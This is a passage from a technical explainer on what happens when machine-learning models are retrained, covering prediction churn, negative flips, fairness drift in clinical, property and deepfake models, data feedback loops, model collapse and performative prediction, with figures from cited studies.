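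Some churn occurs even without new data. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained the same network on the same 10-class image dataset. Its accuracy was always close to 92%, but two runs disagreed on about 8% of the test images. Fixing the starting weights cut the churn to 5.7%. Fixing the order of the training data as well eliminated it on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, whose calculations aren't exactly repeatable, churn was still 3.7%.

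Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared this kind of instability with the effect of new data. They trained neural networks on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. To simulate a small update, they increased the training data from 95% of the dataset to all of it. For a large update, they increased it from half of the dataset to all of it.

| Dataset | Same data, different random seeds | Small update | Large update |
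|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

They conclude that predictions are generally more sensitive to the choice among almost equally good models than to new data. The table supports this for small updates but not for large ones. The comparison is also uneven, because the seed column counts a case if any two models in a group disagree about it, while the update columns compare only two models.

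They also found, more usefully, that the same cases tend to be unstable in both tests. Of the cases that flipped after a small update, 73 to 85% also changed between seeds. For a large update, the figure was 47 to 68%. A team can therefore identify many of the vulnerable predictions before it has any new data, by training several models on the current snapshot with different seeds.

Newer results show higher churn when data are scarce. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of networks on random resamples of the same training set for each of nine chemistry benchmarks, which had 304 to 4,658 training examples. The networks in a pair differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules. This disagreement, or churn, was still 15.2% on the largest dataset, so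 size alone did not determine stability.

These figures probably overstate the churn from routine retraining. Each resample contains only about 63% of the original examples, and two resamples share about 40% of them. Successive snapshots of a growing dataset usually overlap much more.

### Negative flips

Some churn is welcome, because a better model has to change some answers. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. Suppose that, across 1,000 patients, an update corrects 50 predictions and gets 40 wrong that were previously right. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but a doctor who had learned which patients the old model handled well now finds 40 new mistakes.

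Measures of forgetting can also hide negative flips. Ghiani and colleagues show that forgetting on old data, measured against the previous version, equals the share of negative flips minus the share of positive ones. A detector can therefore show no forgetting while missing malware it used to catch, if it corrects as many other errors. In their tests on Android apps, up to 3–6% of previously detected malware escaped after an update, even with methods designed to limit forgetting. These losses matter more than their effect on the average, because attackers can reuse old malware.

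In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found negative flips in releases of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The older versions solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify such cases without using the right answer, but none was best for every task and update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same text often helped.

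### Keeping a new model close to the old one

The most common way to reduce churn without running several models is *distillation*, which trains the new model partly on the old model's predictions. The new model minimises

(1 − α) × loss on the true outcomes + α × loss on the old model's predictions

where α sets how closely it should follow the old model. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) shows that this is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss subject to a limit on churn. It is a deliberate use of one model's outputs to train another, which can also happen unintentionally, as a later section explains.

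However, the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. For example, if the right answer to a yes-or-no case is yes, but the old model gave yes a probability of only 0.2, then with α = 0.5 the new model's target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it can still learn the right answer. With α = 0.7, the target is 0.44, and a new model that fits it perfectly will repeat the mistake.

Ghiani and colleagues used a version that gives extra weight to the cases the old model got right, leaving the new model freer to correct the rest. This roughly halved the negative flips, with competitive detection in most tests. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) instead preserves the correct class's lead over the others. This helps when an update adds new classes, though the model may learn those classes less well.

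Averaging several models also reduces churn, because some of their random differences cancel out. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averages of five networks, each trained on a different resample, had 40 to 54% less churn than single networks. Averaging networks trained on the same resample did not reduce it consistently. They also trained two networks together with a penalty for differences between their predictions, which cut churn by a further median of 45% compared with a plain average of two. Compared with a single network, the pair takes twice as much compute to train, and the average of five takes five times as much.

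A third approach keeps the old model in use. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) trains the new model without restrictions, then combines its outputs with the old model's. One version uses the new model's answer only if that model is more confident than the old one, both at the end of training and on average during it. Another trains a small additional network to combine the two outputs while staying close to the old model's predictions. The table shows the share of negative flips for four of the paper's 13 datasets.

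| Dataset | Ordinary retraining | Distillation | Average of up to seven models | More confident model | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Faces (FairFace) | 12.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Income (Adult) | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 6.4% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Adam and colleagues included only results that were as accurate as ordinary retraining. Their method needs both the old and new models for every prediction. Choosing the more confident model also discards some of the new model's corrections, because going back to the old model's answer can undo a correction as easily as a new error.

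The tests covered a single update and assumed that the old and new data came from the same distribution. Concept drift breaks that assumption. In the first section's example, a hospital hires more doctors, and the chance that a long queue means a long wait falls from 80% to 40%. The old model still predicts a long wait with 80% confidence, while a model trained on the new data predicts a short one with 60% confidence. A rule that picks the more confident model would choose the old one and be right 40% of the time instead of 60%.

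## How can a model that passed a fairness check become biased later?

As a model ages or is updated, its mistakes can fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. A fairness check before release can't rule this out, because it compares the groups only on data from that time. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) defines *fairness drift* as performance drift that differs between subpopulations. In other words, the *fairness gap*, which is the difference in a performance measure between two groups, changes over time.

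### Three definitions of fairness

Whether a model passes the check depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag patients who are likely to be readmitted. Researchers commonly use three criteria:

- *Demographic parity* requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. This share is the group's *acceptance rate*.
- *Equalized odds* requires both error rates to match across groups. The *true-positive rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true-positive rates.
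- *Predictive parity* requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. The share of flags that are right is the *positive predictive value*.

Suppose the classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in groups A and B, and 20% of each group return to hospital. Out of 1,000 people in either group, the classifier flags 160 of the 200 who return and 80 of the 800 who don't. It meets all three criteria. The readmission rate then doubles in group B but stays the same in group A.

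| Measure | Group A, and group B at first | Group B later |
|---|---|---|
| Share readmitted | 20% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate | 24% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 84% |

The classifier still satisfies equalized odds. But it now flags 38% of group B and 24% of group A, which violates demographic parity. Its flags are also correct more often in group B, which violates predictive parity. Whether this harms anyone depends on how the flags are used. If flagged patients get a helpful phone call, group B receives more calls because more of its members need them. If a lender used the same numbers to refuse loans, group B would face more refusals.

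### When an outcome becomes more common in one group

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse this situation in general. They assume label shift within each group: the outcome rate can change, but the inputs typical of each outcome do not. If π is the share of a group with the outcome, then

acceptance rate = π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

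positive predictive value = π × true-positive rate / acceptance rate

As in the first section's influenza example, the true-positive and false-positive rates stay constant, so a frozen classifier that satisfies equalized odds will continue to satisfy it, as Asiaee and Aryan prove. Demographic parity usually stops holding, because a group's acceptance rate changes by the change in π times the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates. In the influenza example, this is 20 × 0.7 = 14 points. Demographic parity continues to hold only if this product is the same in both groups.

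The positive predictive value is especially sensitive to changes in the outcome's rate when the outcome is rare. If the readmission rate rose from 1% to 2%, the acceptance rate would barely change, from 10.7% to 11.4%, but the positive predictive value would almost double, from 7.5% to 14%.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) explains that if outcome rates change by different amounts in each group, predicted probabilities calibrated to the old rates also become miscalibrated by different amounts. In the example, patients in group B with a predicted risk of 30% would now have a true risk of 53%, while the same prediction would still be correct for group A.

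Asiaee and Aryan tested the theory on synthetic data. The equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however large the shift was, while the demographic-parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They built the data to satisfy their assumption, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real shifts satisfy it.

US census data offer some support for the theory. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) reports that, within states, the outcome shifted far more than any of the inputs between 2014 and 2018. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), income models trained on 2014 data had lost accuracy by 2018, but their violations of equal opportunity barely changed. The theory predicts this, although other kinds of shift could also cause it.

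Asiaee and Aryan also propose a repair that estimates each group's new outcome rate from unlabelled data, then sets a separate threshold for each group to restore demographic parity. In one test, it cut the demographic-parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but made the model less fair by another measure, raising the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

### Fixed property values in a moving market

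Fairness can also change while a model's outputs stay fixed. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where homeowners pay tax in proportion to the value the county assigns their homes. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so each assigned value stays in force for three years. It had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones.

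In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessed value to price was about 27% lower for a home worth twice as much as another (calculated from Liu's estimates). Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, and the difference shrank to about 23% before the county changed any assessed values.

The county later introduced a more flexible machine-learning model, first in Chicago in 2021, then in the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. In Chicago, it removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheap homes, although the p-value was 0.03 in one analysis and 0.08 in another. It had no clear effect in either group of suburbs. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate. In the south, market changes had already corrected part of the problem. Prices also stopped rising in 2023 in the southern neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest,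 so the new values there were too high. Someone who evaluated only one area could have mistaken the effects of housing-market changes for effects of the model.

### Ten years of surgical patients

The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 surgical cases involving about a million patients. They trained random forests on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then evaluated the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Race was not an input. They compared women with men, and Black patients with White patients because other racial groups were too small to follow by quarter.

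The models performed unequally for women and men even at the start. Accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women, who had fewer complications. But the true-positive rate was lower for women, by 13.8 points in the readmission model and 17.9 points in the pneumonia model, so neither would have passed a check for equalized odds. Davis and colleagues were mainly interested in how such gaps changed.

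They compared the frozen models with versions updated by a program that tracked calibration across all patients together. When calibration worsened, the program could leave the model unchanged or adjust all its predicted probabilities by a common rule, but it never retrained the random forests. Over ten years it adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

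| Fairness gap | Frozen model | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by race | stable | little change |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | widened | both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | widened | gap returned almost to its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | widened | gap grew more slowly |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | widened | no measurable effect |
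| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | narrowed | gap stayed stable, and so was wider than the frozen model's in later years |

For the accuracy gap by sex in the pneumonia model, the table reports the result of the statistical test, which showed no effect of updating (p = 0.73 to 0.75). But Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating reduced some of the drift.

Fairness measures can also move in opposite directions. As the frozen pneumonia model aged, the gap between women and men widened in accuracy but narrowed in calibration. The calibration gap narrowed only because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same, so nobody benefited. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, which made the calibration gap wider than the frozen model's even though the predictions were better.

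A change in outcome rates alone cannot explain these results. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, each group's false-positive rate would have stayed constant, but it rose for both women and men in all three models. The patients had changed. For example, renal failure was recorded in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and 14.6% in later years, while the pneumonia rate stayed at 2.3%. More patients who did not get pneumonia may therefore have looked high-risk.

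### Why one correction for everyone can favour the larger group

The veterans' cases included 1,580,989 from men and 158,677 from women. Davis and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains why updating the pneumonia model helped men more, though they did not test this by changing the size of the groups.

Suppose 91% of a hospital's patients are men, and a model overestimates every man's risk by 2 percentage points but is right about women. The average overestimate is 0.91 × 2 = 1.82 points. If the hospital subtracts 1.82 points from every prediction, the average becomes correct, but the model still overestimates men's risk by 0.18 points and now underestimates women's risk by 1.82 points.

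If the model instead overestimated women's risk by 2 points and was right about men, the average error would be only 0.18 points. A program that monitored the average might never trigger an update.

Retraining on data from all groups can have a similar effect, because training minimises total error, and a larger group contributes more to it. A flexible model can learn separate patterns for different groups, but only if its inputs distinguish the groups and there is enough data from the smaller one.

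Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give an example where the data differed between places instead of over time. They trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, but in one subgroup the retrained model's AUC was 0.418, worse than chance. A model updated only for the people and inputs most affected by the move had an AUC of 0.748 overall and 0.664 in that subgroup.

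The subgroup result is uncertain. The researchers chose this subgroup because the general update had done badly there, which exaggerates the difference between the two updates. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores also overlap (0.246 to 0.592 for the general update and 0.468 to 0.836 for the targeted one).

### New inputs that only some people have

An update can also disadvantage people who lack a new input. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an update with records of 78,475 emergency visits. The original model predicted hospital admission from information such as age and vital signs. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had three hours after arrival. The researchers compared this update with retraining on the old inputs.

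Each model listed the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The model that used laboratory results listed 38.4% of all the patients whom the hospital later admitted, compared with 35.9% for the ordinarily retrained model. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it listed 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinarily retrained model. The loss occurred in all five racial groups, and the results at a second hospital were similar (4.9% compared with 22.6%).

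This happened mainly because the model had learned that patients without tests are usually less ill. That is true on average, and the new model's predictions for untested patients were better calibrated than before. But an ill patient whom nobody had tested yet now ranked behind many patients with results. The effect could also widen racial gaps, since only 79% of Black patients had results at that point, compared with 85% of White patients.

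Siddappa and colleagues solved most of the problem by changing the list instead of the model. They gave patients without results the share of places they would have had after ordinary retraining. The list then included 18.7% of admitted patients without results and still 38.1% of admitted patients overall. But it included 11.7% of admitted Black patients without results, still below the 14.2% included after ordinary retraining.

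### Continued training of deepfake detectors

Catastrophic forgetting can harm some groups more than others. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell real face images from fake ones, using 11 datasets in order of release from 2019 to 2023. The networks learned only from the labels "real" and "fake". After each stage, the researchers measured fairness by age, gender and skin tone.

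They compared plain incremental updating with six methods meant to limit forgetting, and with retraining on all the data released so far. The table shows inequality between ten skin tones on the first dataset, where 0 means perfect equality. DER++ and GradMatch replay stored images, while SOYO keeps most of the network fixed and learns a small add-on for each dataset.

| Training | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Difference in accuracy |
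|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset only | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.070 |
| All 11, retraining on all data so far | 0.252 | 0.115 | 0.062 |
| All 11, plain incremental updating | 0.597 | 0.445 | 0.414 |
| All 11, DER++ | 0.445 | 0.281 | 0.288 |
| All 11, GradMatch | 0.358 | 0.249 | 0.231 |
| All 11, SOYO | 0.342 | 0.231 | 0.547 |

Retraining on all the data kept the detector about as fair as it had been at the start. The six other methods made it less fair across skin tones on every measure. Gender gaps stayed much smaller with most of these methods.

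Retaining more accuracy did not guarantee greater fairness. SOYO had the highest average accuracy of the six methods, about 93% across all 11 datasets, but also the largest difference in accuracy between skin tones on the first dataset. Accuracy and fairness did not always change together even within one method. With DER++, accuracy on the third dataset fell by only about 6%, yet the accuracy gap between age groups grew more there than on any other dataset. Das and colleagues suggest that the networks lost features specific to certain groups.

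The rarity of some groups in the data explains only part of the unfairness. Replay methods store fewer images of rarer groups, but SOYO matched children's faces to the right add-on as reliably as adults', although children were rare in the data. It did worse for the darkest skin tones than for the lightest, even though the data contained more dark-skinned faces.

Demographic parity is a poor measure for this task. A perfect detector flags exactly the images that are fake, so it violates demographic parity whenever the share of fakes differs between groups. This probably explains why the network retrained on all the data scored 0.252 for skin tone even though it was right about 99% of the time.

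### How reliable are measured changes in fairness?

Small samples can make a fair model look unfair. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give the example of a frozen model with a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups. An auditor estimates the rates from 500 people with the outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other, and the estimates differ by chance. If the auditor records the size of the gap but not its direction, positive and negative errors can't cancel. The average measured gap is then 2 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero.

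The problem also affects comparisons between models. Suppose a frozen model has no true gap and an updated model has a true gap of 5 points. On average, an audit will measure the updated model's gap almost correctly but overstate the frozen model's gap by 2 points, so fairness will seem to have worsened by about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten such audits doesn't help, because they all share the same bias.

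Davis and colleagues avoided this bias by recording which group did better. Das and colleagues ignored which group did better, and they measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten skin tones, which chance can inflate further. But the first test set has 25,608 images, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.070 to 0.547 unless some skin tones had very few images.

A different weakness of the surgical study is that it made many comparisons. It used nine measures for three outcomes and two pairs of groups, with and without model updates. If Davis and colleagues tested a trend for each combination, they ran 108 tests. They did not correct for multiple comparisons but used a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, at which chance alone would produce about one false trend. They describe the study as exploratory. Some estimates for women are also very imprecise. For example, the mortality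 model's initial true-positive rate could have been anywhere from 22.5 points lower for women to 21.5 points higher.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) provides weaker evidence from lending. John retrained models each year on loan data for 2015 to 2024 and measured gaps between racial groups. The demographic-parity gap varied between about 0.01 and 0.03 and the equal-opportunity gap between 0.01 and 0.08, with the largest changes during a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021. The models ranked borrowers only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66. Their F1 scores, which combine the positive predictive value with the true-positive rate, were generally below 0.07. This suggests the models caught fewer than one in twenty defaulters, so a few cases could have produced much of the change in the gaps. The changes could also have come from the yearly retraining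 rather than the recession.

Even a precise measurement may not settle whether an update made a model fairer, because the result can depend on how the records are weighted. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and frozen models that predicted employment from census records in 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by an average of 0.69 percentage points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. The false-positive rate for Black people rose in both cases, by 0.56 and 1.06 points, so an audit should report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

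## What happens when a model's outputs shape its next training data?

A model in use can change the data that later versions learn from. This process, *data feedback*, can work in three ways:

- **Outputs become labels.** A website's model tags photographs, and its next version trains on those tags.
- **Decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.** A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.
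- **Predictions change the outcome.** A model warns that a patient will deteriorate, doctors treat the patient, and the patient stays well.

Almost everything known about these feedback loops comes from mathematics and simulation. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) came closest to field evidence in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They reviewed 100 alerts from a system running in a Toronto hospital, but had to simulate the retraining.

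### Model outputs used as labels

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, so a classifier is right most often if it labels every picture "nurse". Some users then post pictures with these automatic tags, and the next version of the classifier trains on those pictures and tags.

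Suppose a model tags every picture "nurse", and each round adds 1,000 pictures tagged by people and 4,000 tagged by the model. About 4,667 of the 5,000 new tags would be "nurse", so the share of pictures tagged "nurse" in the dataset would climb from 67% towards 93%. If the model instead tagged pictures at random, using "nurse" two thirds of the time, the share would stay at 67%. But random tags would be right for only 56% of pictures, compared with 67% when the model always uses "nurse".

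The general procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first model on examples labelled by people.
2. Collect m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model.
3. Add both to the dataset and train a new model from scratch on everything.
4. Return to step 2.

Taori and Hashimoto track one average, such as the share of nurses. They define the calibration error δ as the most by which a model's labels can differ from its training data on that average. (Calibration here concerns an overall share, not individual predicted probabilities.) They prove that, however many rounds pass, the model's labels differ from the original human data by at most

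(m + k)/m × δ

To see where this comes from, let b be how far off the dataset is once it has settled. A model trained on it can be off by b + δ. In each new batch, the human labels are not off, and the model supplies k/(m + k) of the labels. The dataset stops changing when b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives b = δ × k/m. The model can add another δ, for a total of δ × (m + k)/m.

With 1,000 human labels, 4,000 model labels and an error of 0.02, the bound is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. With 500 human labels among the 5,000, it doubles to 0.20, and with none there is no limit. The bound also isn't useful for the classifier that always outputs "nurse", because its error is at least a third, and five times a third is more than 1.

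The proof assumes that the inputs always come from the same distribution, so the model's tags must not influence which pictures people take. It also assumes that human labelling habits never change, that the calibration error does not grow with the dataset, and that nobody selects which of the model's labels to post. Real websites probably violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

Taori and Hashimoto tried the procedure on three tasks. In the first, a network sorted synthetic images, half of them showing dogs, into ten kinds. In the second, a model described photographs of activities such as cooking, and the researchers looked at activities where human labellers had marked about 70% of the people shown as female. In the third, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences. The researchers counted toxic completions and also quotation marks, which were common in repetitive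 text. The table gives results when the model supplied 80% of new labels.

| Measure | Rounds | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images labelled "dog" | 90 | about 50% | 0.8 points higher |
| People labelled female | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| Toxic completions, random sampling | 13 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, most likely text | 13 | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, random sampling | 13 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
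| Quotation marks per completion, most likely text | 13 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The dog classifier was stable even though it always chose the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto argue that this is because networks that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce its mix of labels among cases they cannot tell apart. The classifier's accuracy also rose by 1.6% because the dataset grew tenfold.

In the second task, most of the imbalance existed before any feedback. The first model labelled 90% of people as female, compared with 70% in the human data, and 16 rounds of feedback added seven percentage points. When people supplied half of the new labels, feedback still added five points. In activities where men were the majority, the share labelled female fell below 10%. Feedback can therefore widen gaps between groups even if the world doesn't change, unlike in most cases of fairness drift.

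The language model was more stable when it drew each word at random from the likely candidates than when a program searched for the most probable text. With the search, the number of quotation marks exceeded the bound. This is consistent with the theorem because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate δ. Deliberately overfitting the model cut the final count from 5.7 to 0.8 but raised its perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 32 to 599.

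These experiments used simulated users, but the worry also arises in practice. Taori and Hashimoto cite researchers at Google who began watermarking their system's translations because they feared the system would train on its own output from the web.

### Model collapse

Language models can also train on text that earlier models generated. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and quality that can follow when this happens repeatedly. Suppose a phrase occurs in one generated sentence in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 such sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the phrase is missing, a model trained only on that sample may never produce it, and later models trained the same way can lose more rare phrases.

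The usual reply is that developers rarely throw away their human data, so phrases in the original text stay in the training set. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showing that accumulated real data can stabilise the loop. It also analyses how quickly a model recovers from an initial error.

Suppose each model trains only on a fresh mixture of human text and its predecessor's output, with the predecessor supplying a share λ. The distance between the model and human text is then multiplied by λ every round. When half the mixture is human, less than a tenth of the initial error remains after four rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data, they protect a good starting point, but any early errors stay in the pool and take longer to correct. If the pool starts at the size of one round's additions and half of every addition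 is human, reducing the error to a tenth takes more than 100 rounds.

Hardt's analysis assumes unlimited data in every round, so a rare phrase never drops out by chance. In his model, training purely on generated text changes nothing. The result shows that a steady supply of human text can outweigh a model's influence, but it leaves out the sampling losses that cause collapse. It also requires text written by humans, and developers who scrape the web can't always tell whether a human wrote what they collect.

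### Outcomes that nobody observes

A model's decisions can determine which labels exist, even when every label is correct. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that sends patrols where past records show crime. Officers find crime only where they go, and what they find becomes the next day's training data.

The researchers modelled this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day, someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

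Even when both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle on an equal split of patrols. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in two parts of Oakland, the split stays near 62% to 38% permanently.

When the rates differ even slightly, for example 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with more crime, though this can take a very long time. With these rates, the larger pile grows roughly as the smaller one to the power of 1.1. If the piles start equal, the smaller one must grow about ten-billion-fold before the patrol ratio reaches ten to one. Discarding old records makes the process much faster. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000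 days, patrols converged on one neighbourhood, whose fair share of patrols was 56.7%.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. If reported crimes and those officers discover count equally, the busier neighbourhood's share under Ensign and colleagues' equations is about 60%, only three percentage points too high. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which the researchers acknowledge is untrue.

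One correction for predictive policing programs is to filter the incidents that patrols discover, discarding more of them in places where patrols are more frequent. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods, the program keeps 10% of the incidents discovered there and 90% of those discovered in the other. If crime rates are equal, both neighbourhoods then contribute equally to the data, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Incidents reported by residents don't need this filter. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, predictions fluctuated widely from run to run, and the filter brought them close to the correct ratio on average.

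The correction works in these simulations because they assign patrols by lottery, so each neighbourhood gets some visits. The real program sent officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime, and an area that nobody visits produces no discoveries to reweight. Lenders that refuse everyone below a fixed score have the same problem, as do employers, who never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

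### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank retrains its model on those outcomes, the new model's predictions can change default rates again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of a group would default if the bank made no predictions, and each predicted percentage point adds half a point to the actual rate:

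actual rate = 6 + 0.5 × predicted rate

The first model predicts 6% and the bank sees 9%. A retrained model predicts 9%, and the bank sees 10.5%. The predictions keep rising in smaller and smaller steps until they settle at 12%. At that point the model is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it helps to create produces the same model.

If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the predictions would grow at every step until they hit a ceiling. Other reactions make the predictions swing back and forth. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so with repeated retraining the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts could behave this way if all drivers avoided the road where a jam was predicted.

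Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the error score that training minimises, and β is the upper limit on how quickly the loss's slope can change as the parameters or the data change. For squared error in the bank example, γ/β is 1, which is why retraining settles when the effect is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. If the loss has no positive minimum curvature, retraining may never settle, however small the effect.

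The paper also simulates credit scoring, using records of 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of ten inputs, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. With repeated retraining, the model settled within a few rounds when adjustments were small and failed to settle when they were large. It also settled for small adjustments when updated one small step at a time, although none of the cases tested met the theory's stricter condition for that method. A model can therefore settle even where the theory doesn't guarantee it. A formula determined how applicants behaved, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react.

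Later theory covers stronger reactions. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, as ridge regression does for large weights. For the bank with an effect of 1.2, a penalty that halves each new prediction makes the predictions settle at 7.5%, but the actual default rate is 15%. Predictions for a group with a base rate of 3% would settle at 3.75%, so the groups are ranked correctly even though every prediction is half the actual default rate. The ranking can also be wrong if the effect differs between groups. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees to more methods that learn continuously as data arrive.

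A stable model can still be bad for the people it affects. At 12%, the bank's predictions are exactly right, but twice as many borrowers default as would have done without them. Feedback can even make a model look more accurate. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes a positive loop in which people follow predictions so closely that measured errors shrink towards zero. For example, sellers might set their prices by a house-price model that later trains on those sales. The paper checks its theory on two synthetic datasets.

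### Hospital alerts

In hospitals, treatment prompted by a model's predictions can make high-risk patients look low-risk in the next training data. Suppose 30% of patients with certain vital signs deteriorate if nobody intervenes. Doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and treatment prevents half of the cases. The records now show a risk of 15%. A model retrained on them predicts 15%, doctors stop treating these patients, and the risk returns to 30%. After the next retraining, the model predicts 30% again and doctors resume treatment, a cycle that resembles the 1, 0, 1, 0 example.

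The 15% is a correct estimate of the risk under treatment, but the doctors need to know the risk without it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem. If a score triggers interventions, a new score fitted to the resulting data becomes miscalibrated once it replaces the old one.

The best-known hospital simulation concerns the opposite loop, in which a wrong prediction causes the outcome it predicted. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation assumed that doctors gave only palliative care, and it recorded the patient as having died. The next version of the model trained on that record.

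The false-positive rate rose from 20% with each update, while a logistic regression's AUC stayed about the same. Among random forests tested year by year, the model retrained without feedback did best, and the one retrained with feedback did worse than a frozen model from 1997. Retraining on only the latest year, which often helps when data drift, was among the worst choices because it gave the false records more weight. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

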